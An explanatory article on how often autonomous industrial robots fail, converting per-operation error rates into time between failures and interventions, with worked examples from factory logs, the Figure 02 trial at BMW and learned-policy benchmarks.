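# How Often Autonomous Industrial Robots Can Fail: Error Rates, Time Between Stops and What Operators Tolerate

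## What counts as a failure when a robot works on its own?

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually a jointed arm, that welds, paints, lifts or assembles things in a factory or handles goods in a warehouse. An engineer programs the classic kind with a series of points in space, and the arm moves through them in the same order all day, with every part sitting in the same fixture.

An autonomous industrial robot uses software to choose its movements from camera and other sensor readings, rather than replaying a fixed script. In the newest machines, that software is a learned policy, a program trained on data to turn those readings into movements. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) rank control methods, starting with fixed trajectories at the lowest level. Next come arms that adjust a few parameters to sensor readings, then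 systems built for one task on one set of hardware, then broadly pretrained models that adapt to a new job with little engineering. The highest level, a robot that takes up an unfamiliar task from an instruction or a demonstration, is still a goal. They argue that for the lighter arms that work near people, the control method now limits usefulness more than the mechanics do.

The two sorts of robot also rely on different people when they stop. Scripted lines have maintenance crews. Jones (1986), in *A Study of Safety and Production Problems and Safety Strategies*, collected production logs from robot lines in four British factories in 1983 and 1984. Electricians helped to clear 84.5% of the stops, fitters 48.1%, and machine operators 0.2%. A robot that picks mixed goods in a warehouse relies more on whoever is working nearby, or on someone watching its cameras from another room, because many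 of its problems can be fixed quickly without tools.

### Repeatability, success rate and MTBF

People call a robot "accurate" or "reliable" based on quite different measures, and a good score on one is very weak evidence of a good score on the others.

Data sheets give repeatability, which is how closely the arm returns to the same taught point. For a small factory arm it is often a few hundredths of a millimetre. That figure describes the gears, motors and position sensors, not whether the part is where the arm is going. Clares' Equipment, a robot user whose troubles Jones recounts, at one time rejected more than 10% of the parts it processed, though its arms could have been returning to their taught points perfectly. Better fixtures solved part of the problem, and the firm then found that the machines feeding its robots also had to become far more accurate.

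An operation, or cycle, is one repetition of the robot's task, such as one pick from a bin. The error rate per operation, written *p*, is the share of operations that fail, and the success rate is 1 − *p*. The success rate is the relevant measure for a learned policy, because the policy has to determine where the object is and how to hold it in every operation, and it can get that wrong even when every motor works.

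Mean time between failures, or MTBF, is the average running time between failures. On a robot's data sheet "failures" usually means hardware breakdowns and nothing else, so a dropped part or a grasp at empty air leaves the figure untouched. (Usage wobbles even here. Golda, Kampa and Paprocka (2018) include the repair time in MTBF, which hardly matters when breakdowns are months apart and matters a good deal when stops come every few minutes.)

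### Why a robot that seldom breaks can stop all day

*The Review of Reliability Factors Related to Industrial Robots* (2020) reports that the mean time between failures (MTBF) of robot hardware rose from about 500 hours for the Unimate, the first industrial robot, to 8,000 hours for the next generation, about 30,000 at Toyota, and the 50,000 to 60,000 hours that makers now declare. *The fake news about robots and their reliability* (Sickler, 2019) lists makers' claims of 40,000 to 100,000 hours. At 100,000 hours, a robot would average more than eleven years of continuous running between failures.

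An MTBF of 100,000 hours describes how often breakdowns occur across a group of robots, not how long each robot lasts. A thousand robots that run for 100 hours each and have one breakdown between them have an MTBF of 100,000 hours. If the failure rate is constant, a robot has about a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of running for its whole MTBF without a breakdown. A plant with a hundred such arms should expect a breakdown every 1,000 hours, or roughly every six weeks if it runs around the clock. Gears and bearings also wear out, and the same review puts a typical robot's life at 10 to 15 years.

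Plant records can also show much lower reliability than the claims. *Case Study on Reliability of Automotive Painting Shop Robots* used seven years of maintenance data from a car plant and found that individual robots had a 15% to 62% chance of running 10,000 hours without failure. The study assumes a constant failure rate, which makes that chance e^(−10,000/MTBF), so the figures correspond to MTBFs of about 5,300 and 21,000 hours. Even the higher figure is only about half of the lowest claim that Sickler lists. One plant does not refute every data sheet, since the robots, the duty and the definition of a failure may all differ.

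But suppose the claims are true. The arm is one link in a chain that also includes a gripper, sensors, cables, a feeder and a conveyor, and when any link fails the whole cell (the robot together with the equipment around it) stops. For links in series the failure rates add:

1/MTBF of the cell = 1/MTBF of the arm + 1/MTBF of the gripper + 1/MTBF of the feeder + …

If a robot cell has an arm that breaks every 50,000 hours, a gripper that needs attention every 20 hours and a feeder that jams every 5 hours, the cell stops about every 4 hours. Replacing the arm with one that never breaks would increase the average time between stops by about one second.

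The logs that Jones collected show the same thing in practice. They cover 70 scripted robots on seven production systems, which stopped 5,602 times in 5,844.5 hours of production, or about once an hour. The median stop, among those with a logged duration, lasted 4.6 minutes. Together, the stops took up 20.8% of production time. The robots themselves had an availability (the share of scheduled time in which a machine is able to work) of 99.2%, which Jones calls enviable. These were 1980s machines, some of them hydraulic, and a component failed every 347 robot-hours, a rate no buyer would accept today. Even so, broken robot components, such as cables, fuses and power supplies, caused only 185 of the stops. The other 5,417 had other causes.

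### Is 80% of the trouble really outside the robot?

A common claim about robot maintenance is that about 80% of failures have nothing to do with the robot. Sickler, who was president of a company that sold robot monitoring, gives this figure and adds that the average cell stops every 87 minutes and is out of action 12% of the time. Sickler credits the figures to data from more than 400 factories in a paper in the *International Journal of Performability Engineering*, but doesn't name the paper. Formic, a company that supplies robots for an hourly fee, repeats the 80% and attributes it to the journal and "a survey of 400 factory owners". Factory logs and owners' opinions are very different kinds of evidence, so the origin of the 80% figure is doubtful.

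The logs in Jones nonetheless partly support the familiar 80% figure. Robot problems caused 29.2% of the stops, and about 70% came from other causes such as jammed equipment, failed welds and parts that varied too much. But the robot's share includes the tools on the end of the arm, which account for 8.4% of all stops. Without the tools, the robot's share falls to about 21%. So 80% is roughly right for these lines if a welding gun or gripper doesn't count as part of the robot, and too high if it does. It is also an average over very different systems. Robot problems caused 6% of the stops on an arc-welding line and 41% on one of the big spot-welding lines.

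Counting stops also understates the robot's share of the lost time, because robot problems take longer to fix. In Jones's data, they made up 29% of the stops but about 41% of the downtime. Sickler seems to overlook this difference in estimating that robot problems take up about 2.5% of a cell's time. That figure is close to 20% of 12%, a calculation that works only if robot stops are no longer than the others. Yet a few lines later Sickler says that actual robot breakdowns take much longer to fix than most other failures.

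*The Review of Reliability Factors Related to Industrial Robots* reports that Canadian users surveyed in 2000 named different main causes of failure, which were software, human error and circuit boards. Only a little over half of the companies surveyed kept any reliability records.

A bigger problem with applying the 80% to autonomous robots is how it treats varied parts. In Jones's logs, "part variation" caused 7.5% of the stops and counts as a cause outside the robot. This is reasonable for a scripted arm, which nobody expects to cope with a part of the wrong shape. But a buyer pays for an autonomous robot so that it can handle varied parts, so a stop caused by a misshapen part is a failure of the robot's policy.

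### Failures sorted by consequence

The causes of a failure matter to whoever has to repair the robot, but the consequences matter more in deciding whether the robot is worth running. The same small mishap can have very different consequences. For example, a robot that uses a suction cup to move groceries from a bin to a customer's box might reach for a glass jar.

| Class of failure | What happens | What the records show |
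|---|---|---|
| Corrected by the robot | The jar slips back into the bin, a vacuum sensor registers the loss, and the robot picks again | A few lost seconds and no intervention |
| Needs an intervention | The jar wedges against the side of the bin, and the robot stops and signals for help | One intervention |
| Undetected error | Two jars come up stuck together, and both go into the box | A successful pick |
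| Damage to goods or equipment | The jar breaks over the rest of the order | Usually an intervention, plus spoiled goods and cleaning |
| Injury | The arm restarts while a worker is picking out the glass | An accident report, if someone files one |

An intervention is any event in which a person must help, reset or restart the robot before work can continue. Mean time between interventions (MTBI) is the running time divided by the number of interventions in that time. The event in the first row counts as a failed operation if each grasp is scored separately, but not if an item counts as a success whenever it eventually reaches the box. Two robots that behave identically can therefore have different reported success rates.

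Undetected errors deserve the most suspicion because they make the figures look better. A looser check on whether a pick has worked means the robot stops less often, which raises its MTBI, but more customers receive the wrong groceries.

Stoppage logs don't record errors that never interrupt production. Jones reports that about 94% of logged stops involved no damage and no particular threat of it. Machinery was damaged in 220 cases, or 3.9%, most of them on two lines where 23 robots worked close together. One stop involved an injury, when a clamp failed and a safety screen came down on a worker's head.

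The factory recorded one injury in 5,602 stops, but its treatment book listed more than 45 cuts, weld flashes and particles in the eye from work with the robots in 1983. The two records cover different periods, but people were plainly getting hurt without the line stopping. Interventions are also dangerous because they bring people inside the fence. In that factory, someone restarted a welding system without realising that a colleague was still inside, and the turntable knocked him off his feet. Injury is covered by separate standards, which are expressed in dangerous failures per hour and are stricter around untrained people.

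### How established industries keep count

Chip factories settled many of the rules for counting equipment failures long ago. The industry association SEMI publishes a specification called E10, which gives makers and users of manufacturing equipment a common method for measuring its reliability. SEMI describes E10 as one of the two most widely used standards of its type in the field. *Practical Reliability Engineering for Semiconductor Equipment* (Weidman, 2009) explains how a working engineer applied the counting rules.

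Under E10 an assist is an unplanned interruption after which a human operator or a host computer gets the machine going again, nobody replaces any part other than specified consumables, and the machine then runs within its specification. Every other unplanned interruption is a failure. Interrupts are the two added together, which gives

1/MTBI = 1/MTBA + 1/MTBF

where the three terms stand for mean time between interrupts, assists and failures. Weidman's machines had a specified MTBF of 250 hours. If such a machine also needed an assist every 10 hours, it would stop about every 9.6 hours, and a buyer who had read only the 250 would be in for a surprise.

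GlobalSpec's *Successfully Utilizing CMMS/EAM Systems* gives a worked example of a robot that drops one drive every two hours, stopping production for five minutes each time. Over a week of fourteen 12-hour shifts, the stops add up to seven lost hours, which costs the plant $70,000 at its rate of $10,000 an hour. Under E10, each drop counts as an assist as long as nobody has to replace a part, so none of them lowers the robot's MTBF.

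Weidman also separates faults from failures. A fault is anything that has gone wrong, while a failure is a problem with the equipment itself. If a transport mechanism jams on particles that are normal to the process, that is a failure, but if it jams on a wrench that someone left inside, it is only a fault. The distinction is fair to the manufacturer, but people can still disagree about how to classify a picking robot that jams on a loose plastic bag. It counts as a failure if loose bags are normal to the process, as they surely are in most warehouses.

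Repair times can mislead in a similar way. Mean time to repair, as E10 defines it, leaves out maintenance delays, whereas mean time to restore includes them. Mean time to restore therefore corresponds to the recovery time a production manager deals with, which runs from the stop until the robot is working again and includes the wait for a person. Damage to the product is counted separately. Weidman counts broken wafers per wafer handled and gives a practical requirement of fewer than one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. The machines broke fewer than one in 300,000.

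Warehouses often count failures per task as well. Exotec, which makes robots that fetch goods from storage racks, tracks mean missions before obstruction (a blocked path or a traffic jam) and mean missions before intervention, when a person has to step in. With a count per mission, idle time doesn't improve a robot's score, but converting missions into hours requires the robot's speed. The two measures are also informative together. If a fleet averaged 500 missions before an obstruction and 5,000 before an intervention, at most one obstruction in ten would have needed a person. E10 would hide that difference because it counts a restart by the host computer and a restart by a person both as assists.

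## How does an error rate become a time between failures?

Converting failures per operation into a time between failures takes only one more number, the robot's speed. Suppose a robot performs *R* operations an hour and a share *p* of them fail. In *T* hours it performs *RT* operations, and on average *RTp* of those fail. Dividing the hours by the failures gives

mean time between failures = T / (RTp) = 1 / (Rp)

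"Failure" here means a failed operation, such as a missed pick, not a hardware breakdown. At 600 operations an hour and 99% success, a robot fails 600 × 0.01 = 6 times an hour, or once every ten minutes.

| Success rate | Operations per failure | Time between failures at 600 operations an hour | Time between failures at one operation every 84 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 2 minutes | 28 minutes |
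| 99% | 100 | 10 minutes | 2 h 20 min |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1 h 40 min | 23 h 20 min |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 16 h 40 min | 233 h 20 min |

The last column uses the cycle time that a humanoid robot had to meet in a BMW plant in 2025. The time between failures depends on the error rate, which is ten times smaller at a 99.9% success rate than at 99%, even though the two success rates differ by less than one percentage point.

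The time between failures depends as much on speed as on accuracy. *LIBERO-Industry* (2026), a benchmark for robot handling under factory conditions, converts intervals of 4, 5 and 6 seconds between products into 900, 720 and 600 opportunities an hour. At 99% success, shortening the interval from 6 seconds to 4 cuts the time between failures from 10 minutes to 6 minutes 40 seconds. A slow robot therefore looks more reliable than a fast one with the same error rate when failures are counted per hour.

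The formula also counts only running time. If every failure stops the robot for five minutes, the 99% robot runs for ten minutes and then waits for five, so it stops four times per clock hour rather than six. The count is lower only because the robot stands still for a third of the time. *LIBERO-Industry* avoids this problem by separating opportunities from good-part throughput, which is the number of successful products divided by the total observed time. This robot has a nominal 600 opportunities an hour and completes 396 good picks.

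A buyer who wants an average of *T* hours between failures can use the same formula to find the required error rate, 1/(*RT*), where *R* is the number of operations per hour. An average of one failure per ten-hour shift requires a success rate of about 99.983% at 600 operations an hour, but only about 99.77% at one operation every 84 seconds.

### The chance of a shift without a failure

When failures occur at random and average one per shift, about 37% of shifts have none and 8% have three or more.

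The calculation is short. Each operation succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. If no operation's result depends on any other's, the chance that all *n* operations in a shift succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is very close to −*p*, which gives the approximation

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

Here *np* is the expected number of failures in the shift. The approximation comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes how many rare, unrelated events occur in a given period. The chance of exactly *k* failures is e^(−np)(np)^k / k!. The clean-shift formula is the same as the formula for hardware with a constant failure rate, with operations in place of hours. FIRGELLI Automations' *Robot Mean Time Between Failures (MTBF) Calculator* gives the hardware formula as e^(−λt) for *t* hours of running. For failed operations, the hourly failure rate λ is *Rp*.

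| Success rate | Chance of a clean ten-hour shift at 600 operations an hour (6,000 operations) | Chance of a clean ten-hour shift at one operation every 84 seconds (428 operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | effectively zero | effectively zero |
| 99% | effectively zero | 1.4% |
| 99.9% | 0.25% | 65% |
| 99.99% | 55% | 96% |

The 99.99% robot in the middle column averages 16 hours 40 minutes between failures, which is much longer than its shift, but it still fails during nearly half of its shifts.

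Both the exact formula and the approximation assume that failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the chance of the next. The average time between failures doesn't depend on this assumption, because 100 failures in 10,000 operations average one per 100 operations in any order. But if failures come in clusters, more shifts will have no failures than the formula predicts, and the other shifts will have more failures on average.

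*Practice Is Not Free* (2026) provides a little direct evidence, from a real robot, that failures are independent. The robot repeatedly tried to place a cube on a tray. It succeeded on 62% of attempts made straight after a failure, the same rate as overall. But the study covered only five sessions, and comparing neighbouring attempts can't show whether a whole session went badly. In one of the two test conditions, five of the six interventions came from a single session. The robot also failed more than a third of the time, so the result may not apply to one that fails once in 10,000 operations. Failures that rare could well have a particular cause, such as a bad batch of parts, that lasts until somebody removes it.

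### Steps within an operation

A single pick or load consists of several steps. The robot has to find the object, grasp it, carry it and put it down, and the operation succeeds only if every step does. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) models a robot's task in this way, as *n* steps that each have their own probability of success. Without retries, the chance of completing the task is the product

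p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where, unlike elsewhere, each *p* stands for a success rate. At 85% per step, the rate in one of the paper's examples, a task of ten steps succeeds only 20% of the time. (Letting the robot detect a failed step and try it again raises that figure a great deal.)

If each of an operation's five steps succeeds 99% of the time, the whole operation succeeds 95.1% of the time. At 600 operations an hour, the robot then fails every two minutes, rather than every ten minutes as it would if the whole operation succeeded 99% of the time. To reach 99% for the whole operation, each step has to succeed about 99.8% of the time. When the error rates are small, adding them gives a close estimate of the operation's error rate, which in this example is roughly 5%.

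Multiplying the steps' success rates is exact only if each rate is measured under the conditions the previous step leaves when it succeeds. An engineer might test "place the part" a thousand times, always with the part held squarely in the gripper. In production, the robot sometimes picks the part up crooked, which counts as a successful grasp but spoils the placement. The product of the two measured rates will then be higher than the robot's actual success rate.

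Multiplying the success rates of single steps can also give too low an estimate. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested software agents, not robots, on chains of dependent tasks. One model, GPT-5.5, passed an average of 94.9% of the tasks when it did them one at a time, which would predict about 35% for a chain of twenty. It completed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, because a model working through a chain did not have to pass every intermediate check again. *APIFlow-Bench* attributes the rest to real competence and concludes that treating the steps as independent doesn't explain these results.

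Measuring the whole operation is safer. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) defines a failure by whether the robot completed its task, so nobody has to label each moment of an attempt as good or bad. The step error rates are still useful for finding which step to fix.

### Robots within a fleet

Failures across a fleet add up in the same way as failures of the parts in a cell. With *m* identical robots working at once, the mean time between failures anywhere in the fleet is

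1 / (mRp)

At 600 operations an hour, a robot with 99.9% success fails every 100 minutes. Ten of these robots produce a failure every ten minutes, as often as a single robot with 99% success. A hundred robots with 99.99% success also produce one every ten minutes. A company that expands from one robot to a hundred without adding people to look after them therefore needs an error rate a hundred times lower to keep interruptions as far apart as before.

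The chance of a shift with no failures falls as robots are added, even if each robot is very reliable. If each robot has a 95% chance of finishing a shift without a failure, and failures are independent, the chance that ten robots all do so is about 60%.

The expected number of failures per shift depends on how many robots are working at the same time, not how many the company owns. Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg* reports that the newest robot in BMW's trials works for four to five hours, after which another can take over while it charges. Two robots that take turns this way together have the same expected number of failures per shift as one robot that never needs charging.

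### The targets for Figure 02 at BMW

Figure AI, a Californian company, makes human-shaped robots. In 2025 its Figure 02 model worked in the body shop of BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where it took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture for conventional robots to weld. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* lists three targets:

- a cycle time of 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading
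- all three parts correctly loaded in more than 99% of cycles per shift
- zero interventions per shift, counting pauses as well as resets

The robot can complete 428 cycles of 84 seconds in a ten-hour shift. At exactly 99% success, it would make about four bad loads per shift, or one every 2 hours 20 minutes on average. The chance of a shift with no bad loads would be 0.99⁴²⁸, or about 1.4%. To raise that chance to 95%, the success rate would have to be about 99.988%, or one bad load in roughly 8,300 cycles.

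Two details make the accuracy target stricter than a plain 99%. First, a cycle counts only if all three parts are right, so the robot has to place each part correctly about 99.67% of the time. A robot with 99% success per part would get only 97% of its cycles right and make nearly 13 bad loads a shift. Second, the target applies to each shift separately, and five bad loads are enough to miss it. If failures are independent, a robot with a long-run success rate of exactly 99% per cycle would miss the target in about 43% of its shifts by chance. It would need a long-run rate of about 99.5% to meet the target in 95% of shifts.

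A robot can meet both the second target, which permits four bad loads per shift, and the third, which permits no interventions, because a bad load doesn't always need a person. The robot might detect that a part is sitting badly and push it into place, although if it does so before the cycle ends, the load may count as correct. Sensors on the fixture might reject the load and let the robot try again. The error might also go undetected, so that the welding robots join a misplaced part to the car, which is much worse than a stop. Interventions can also happen without a bad load, for instance when the robot loses its balance or a worker pauses it as a precaution.

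If a share *f* of bad loads needs a person, interventions come every 1/(Rpf) hours on average. If there are about four bad loads per shift and one in four needs help, the robot would average about one intervention per shift and have a 34% chance of a shift with none. For a 95% chance of a shift with none, only about one bad load in 83 could need a person. A robot with 99% accuracy can therefore meet the zero-intervention target only if it or the equipment around it handles nearly all of its mistakes.

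### What Figure and BMW reported

Figure did not publish results for these three targets, as Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) noted. The company instead reported that the robots loaded more than 90,000 parts, ran for more than 1,250 hours and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. It also reported "minimal hardware failures" and named the forearm as the part that failed most, without giving a count.

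Later statements from BMW and Figure don't give the earlier robot's success rate or number of interventions either. BMW Group's *Leipzig debut* (2026), a press release about its next humanoid project, repeats the totals and describes the earlier robot as having worked "reliably and with absolute precision". When the successor model, Figure 03, arrived at Spartanburg in mid-2026, neither Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* nor Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) added either number for the earlier robot.

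Other writers have reported the targets as results. A blog post on stephenvantran.pages.dev (2026) states that the robot consistently met its 84-second cycle, exceeded 99% accuracy per shift and needed human help at a rate that "trended toward zero". It offers no measurements, and its numbers are the ones Figure lists as requirements. iFactory's *BMW Spartanburg Figure 02 Pilot*, a software vendor's page, dates the 30,000-car milestone to October 2024. That date can't be right, because Del Rey (2025), in *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI*, quotes a BMW spokesperson as saying that the robot practised only outside production hours until some time in March 2025, and that a single robot then began working during live production.

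The totals do allow a check on speed. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts take 30,000 cycles, or one for each of the 30,000 cars. At the target of 84 seconds per cycle, that would take 700 hours. Figure reports at least 1,250 hours, or one cycle every 150 seconds. The robot therefore averaged about 56% of its target pace over the whole deployment.

| | Target pace | Average from the reported totals |
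|---|---|---|
| Time per cycle | 84 seconds | 150 seconds |
| Parts per ten hours of running | 1,284 | 720 |
| Cycles in 1,250 hours | about 53,600 | about 30,000 |

The robot may still have met its cycle-time target. It may have loaded parts in 84 seconds and then waited for the line, since it can't load the fixture until the door opens. It may have been slow in the first weeks and fast by the end, or the 1,250 hours may include practice runs or stops. Without a log of the individual cycles, it is impossible to tell these explanations apart or to calculate an error rate from the totals. Everything that Figure and BMW have published is consistent with either 300 bad loads in 30,000 cycles, which is a 99% success rate, or about four, which is 99.988%.

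Figure's earlier claims are no easier to convert. In a November 2024 post reproduced by Robotic Gizmos, the company said its robots were working "400% faster with a 7x higher success rate". Taken literally, this means the earlier success rate was at most about 14%, because no rate can exceed 100%, but it leaves the new rate unknown. If the company meant that failures had become seven times rarer, the post doesn't give either rate. The same month, BimmerLife's *Humanoid Robot Figure 02 Flexes Upgrades at BMW Plant Spartanburg* (2024) reported up to 1,000 placements a day. If a placement is one part, that is about 78% of what the later target would require in a ten-hour shift.

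The newer robot's speed is still changing. In June 2026 Figure 03 was sorting car parts at Spartanburg, and a BMW vice president told reporters that the robots were "still slower than humans" but advancing fast, according to The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026). If Figure doubles the robot's speed and leaves its error rate unchanged, the time between failures will halve.

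## Why can average accuracy mislead?

At a fixed speed, a robot's success rate and failure frequency give the same information. If the robot makes R attempts per hour and each fails with probability p, the average time between failures is 1/(Rp) hours. The frequency is easier to picture, but both figures count every failure as equally bad.

Two hypothetical warehouse robots each pick 600 items an hour. Each attempts 6,000 picks and fails on 60, so both have a 99% success rate and fail every ten minutes on average. The first robot detects every failed pick and tries again, which takes six seconds. The retry works 57 times, and a person clears each of the other three failures in two minutes. The second robot detects only 45 of its failures, and each time it stops for five minutes to wait for help. It doesn't detect the other 15.

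| | Robot that retries | Robot that stops |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate at the first attempt | 99% | 99% |
| Interventions | 3 | 45 |
| Wrong or missing items passed on | 0 | 15 |
| Time to get through 6,000 picks | 10 h 12 min | 13 h 45 min |
| Running time between interventions | about 3 h 20 min | about 13 min |

Frequency does matter more than accuracy here, but only the frequency of interventions, and even that leaves out the 15 bad orders.

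### A few hard items

A robot's success rate depends partly on the items it has to pick. *Cartman* (2017) describes the robot that won the Amazon Robotics Challenge, a picking contest. In a long test with 17 items, a pair of scissors accounted for 40% of all failed grasps. If the robot tried every item equally often, it failed on the scissors about eleven times as often as on the average other item, and removing the scissors would cut its failure rate by more than a third.

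A robot's average success rate can be high because its software chooses easy items. Wang, van Baar and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success*, used records from Amazon robots that lift goods with several suction cups. When the robots mostly took items lying clear of the pile, about 11 picks succeeded for each failure (92%). When they picked at random, and so took more items that lay partly under others, about 4.4 succeeded for each failure (81%).

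Hard items can also cause failures to cluster. *Non-Markov Policies to Reduce Sequential Failures in Robot Bin Picking* (Sanders, Danielczuk et al., 2020) describes a system that succeeded 95% of the time on ordinary objects and as little as 63% on awkward ones. A failed grasp often leaves the bin looking the same as before, so software that uses only the current image repeats the grasp and fails again. Porous fabric, for example, looks like a good target for a suction cup because a depth camera doesn't detect the holes. On heaps of such objects, giving the robot a memory of its failed grasps raised the number of picks per hour by 107%.

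*Practice Is Not Free* found no such clustering when a robot kept placing the same cube. Failures seem to be independent unless their cause is still there at the next attempt. Clustering can also mean fewer interruptions for the people nearby. If one piece of fabric causes ten failures, someone may need to visit only once to take it out of the bin, but they may need to visit ten times if the failures are spread over a shift.

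Sometimes most of the failures behind an average come from one type of fault rather than one item. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that 65% of failed attempts in a Siemens packaging trial involved bag contents left on top of the product.

### Failures that cost only time

*Stow* (2025) reports on an Amazon robot that pushes goods into crowded fabric shelves. People checked the results of 100,000 attempts and counted 85.86% as successes. That means a failure about every minute and a half, but the robots still stored 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people working on the same floor.

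About two-thirds of the failures only wasted time. In 9.31% of attempts, the robot failed to insert the item but kept hold of it and returned it to the queue. Items fell to the floor in 3.77% of attempts and were damaged in 0.24%. The remaining failures, 0.82% of attempts, were other defects, such as an item hanging out of its bin.

Drops mostly have the same causes as the harmless failures, but the robot doesn't detect the lack of space or the poor fit and lets go anyway. For example, a soft toy in a plastic bag bent against the edge of a bin, pushed back too weakly for the force sensors to register, and slid to the floor. Detection therefore largely determines whether a problem delays the robot by a few seconds or takes up a person's time.

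The 85.86% average also combines two different jobs. The robot succeeded in 90.7% of attempts when it put an item into free space, but in only 66.7% when it first had to push other items aside. Fuller shelves would lower the average even if the robot did each job as well as before.

### Why performance can decay under repetition

Most robot benchmarks last seconds or minutes, and reliability over one length of time doesn't guarantee reliability over another, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field. In a typical test, a person arranges the scene, the robot makes one attempt, and the person tidies up before the next.

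On a production line, each cycle starts from the state the previous one left. A part may lie slightly off its mark, or the arm may have stopped in an unusual position. If a learned policy's training demonstrations all began with a tidy scene and ended in success, it has seen few such starts. It makes larger errors from unfamiliar starts, and those errors can leave the next start even further from its training data.

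*RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured part of this effect in simulation by replaying recorded movements up to a point where an attempt had gone wrong and then letting a policy take over. The policy UnifoLM succeeded in 98.83% of attempts from tidy starts but only 48.00% from these disturbed ones. Another policy, π0.5, did worse from tidy starts (94.17%) but better from disturbed ones (64.40%). The benchmark keeps only situations from which a set of reference policies recovered between 10% and 90% of the time, so 48% isn't UnifoLM's recovery rate after a typical error.

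A rough calculation shows how much this could matter over a long run. Suppose every failure leaves a disturbed scene and every success restores a tidy one. If *a* is the chance of failing from a tidy start and *r* the chance of succeeding from a disturbed one, the long-run error rate is

a / (a + r)

For UnifoLM, this gives an error rate of 0.0117 / (0.0117 + 0.48), or 2.4%, about twice its rate in single trials. Its failures would come in runs of about two. For π0.5 the result is 8.3%, so UnifoLM would still fail less often despite being worse at recovering, because its runs of failures start so rarely. The calculation is optimistic in one respect, since one success doesn't always undo the effects of earlier failures.

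Tests that don't reset the scene between jobs are still new. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes seven such tasks in a simulated factory, but does not yet compare any policies on them.

### The Habilis-β test

*Habilis-β* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison, in simulation and on a real robot. Habilis-β is a vision-language-action model, a learned policy that also takes a written instruction. Its maker, Tommoro Robotics, compared it with Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5.

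Each policy repeated its task for one hour. In simulation, an intervention was a forced reset whenever the robot ran out of time. The limit was 15 seconds for emptying a small bin into a larger one and for placing a pair of shoes, and 30 seconds for stacking three bowls. On the real robot, an operator recorded an intervention when the robot ran out of time or the operator had to stop it, for instance with the emergency stop. The two main measures are MTBI and the number of tasks completed per hour.

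The real robot was a two-armed humanoid. It had to pick one object with each hand from bins holding more than 100 objects and drop both into a box moving on a conveyor. Staff shuffled the bins after five interventions in a row, and refilled them if they were less than 10% full and the robot had failed three times in a row. Both rules cut short the runs of failures that Sanders and colleagues described, which probably helps the weaker policies most.

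| Policy and training | Tasks per hour | MTBI (seconds) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulation, average of three tasks** | | | |
| π0.5, standard data | 120.5 | 30.5 | 47.8% |
| π0.5, play and cyclic data | 207.1 | 49.9 | 69.3% |
| Habilis-β without speed-up | 250.5 | 72.4 | 76.8% |
| Habilis-β | 572.6 | 39.2 | 78.5% |
| **Real humanoid** | | | |
| π0.5, standard data | 19 | 46.1 | 19.6% |
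| π0.5, play and cyclic data | 79 | 94.6 | 67.5% |
| Habilis-β | 124 | 137.4 | 82.7% |

"Play" data comes from people steering a robot with no set task, and includes many fumbles and corrections. "Cyclic" data records the same task repeated many times without a reset, so it includes the transition from one cycle to the next. The speed-up shortens movements through empty space in the training data but doesn't change the careful movements near objects.

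Much of Habilis-β's lead over π0.5 comes from the training data. On the real robot, Habilis-β completed 6.5 times as many tasks as π0.5 trained on standard data, but only about 1.6 times as many as π0.5 trained on the play and cyclic data. GR00T N1.5 also improved with that data, from 33 tasks an hour to 63.

These gains fit the explanation that policies fail under repetition because they weren't trained on it. They don't prove it, because the play data and the cyclic data were added together and either could have produced the gains. Kang and colleagues also write that policies with high single-trial success "deteriorate rapidly under repetition", but they base this on early experiments for which they give no figures, and a total for the hour can't show whether a robot got worse during it.

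Even the best result is far from what a factory could leave alone. An MTBI of 137.4 seconds means about 26 interventions an hour.

### Why MTBI needs a throughput figure

In simulation, Habilis-β and π0.5 with standard data had similar mean times between interventions (MTBI), at 39.2 and 30.5 seconds. But Habilis-β finished nearly five times as many tasks in the hour, so it needed far fewer interventions per task.

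| | Interventions per hour | Interventions per completed task | Time to complete 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, standard data | 118 | 0.98 | 8.3 hours |
| Habilis-β without speed-up | 50 | 0.20 | 4.0 hours |
| Habilis-β | 92 | 0.16 | 1.7 hours |

π0.5 needed about one intervention for every task it completed, and Habilis-β about one for every six. These ratios are approximate because the published figures are averages over three tasks. The average success rates imply about 1.09 and 0.27 interventions per completed task, which is still a fourfold difference.

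The two versions of Habilis-β show the problem more clearly because their success rates are almost equal. The slower one has nearly twice the MTBI, so a buyer who compared only MTBI would choose it. But it would take more than twice as long to complete the same 1,000 tasks and need no fewer interventions. Its only advantage is that it needs help less often per hour, which might matter to someone who has other work to do.

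A robot can even get credit on MTBI for doing nothing. In the three simulated tasks, a robot that never moved would hit the time limit after 15, 15 and 30 seconds, for an average MTBI of 20 seconds. GR00T N1.5 with standard data scored 20.4 seconds while completing 1.2 tasks an hour. The 30.5 seconds for π0.5 is less impressive compared with the motionless robot's 20, which a longer time limit would have raised.

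In real use, a slow robot can run longer between failures than a faster, more accurate one. The shelf-stocking robot in *From Pixels to Shelf* (2025) handled 98.3% of objects successfully and took 68.2 seconds over each, so it failed about once every 67 minutes. A robot with 99% success at 600 picks an hour fails more than six times as often, although it handles over ten times as many objects.

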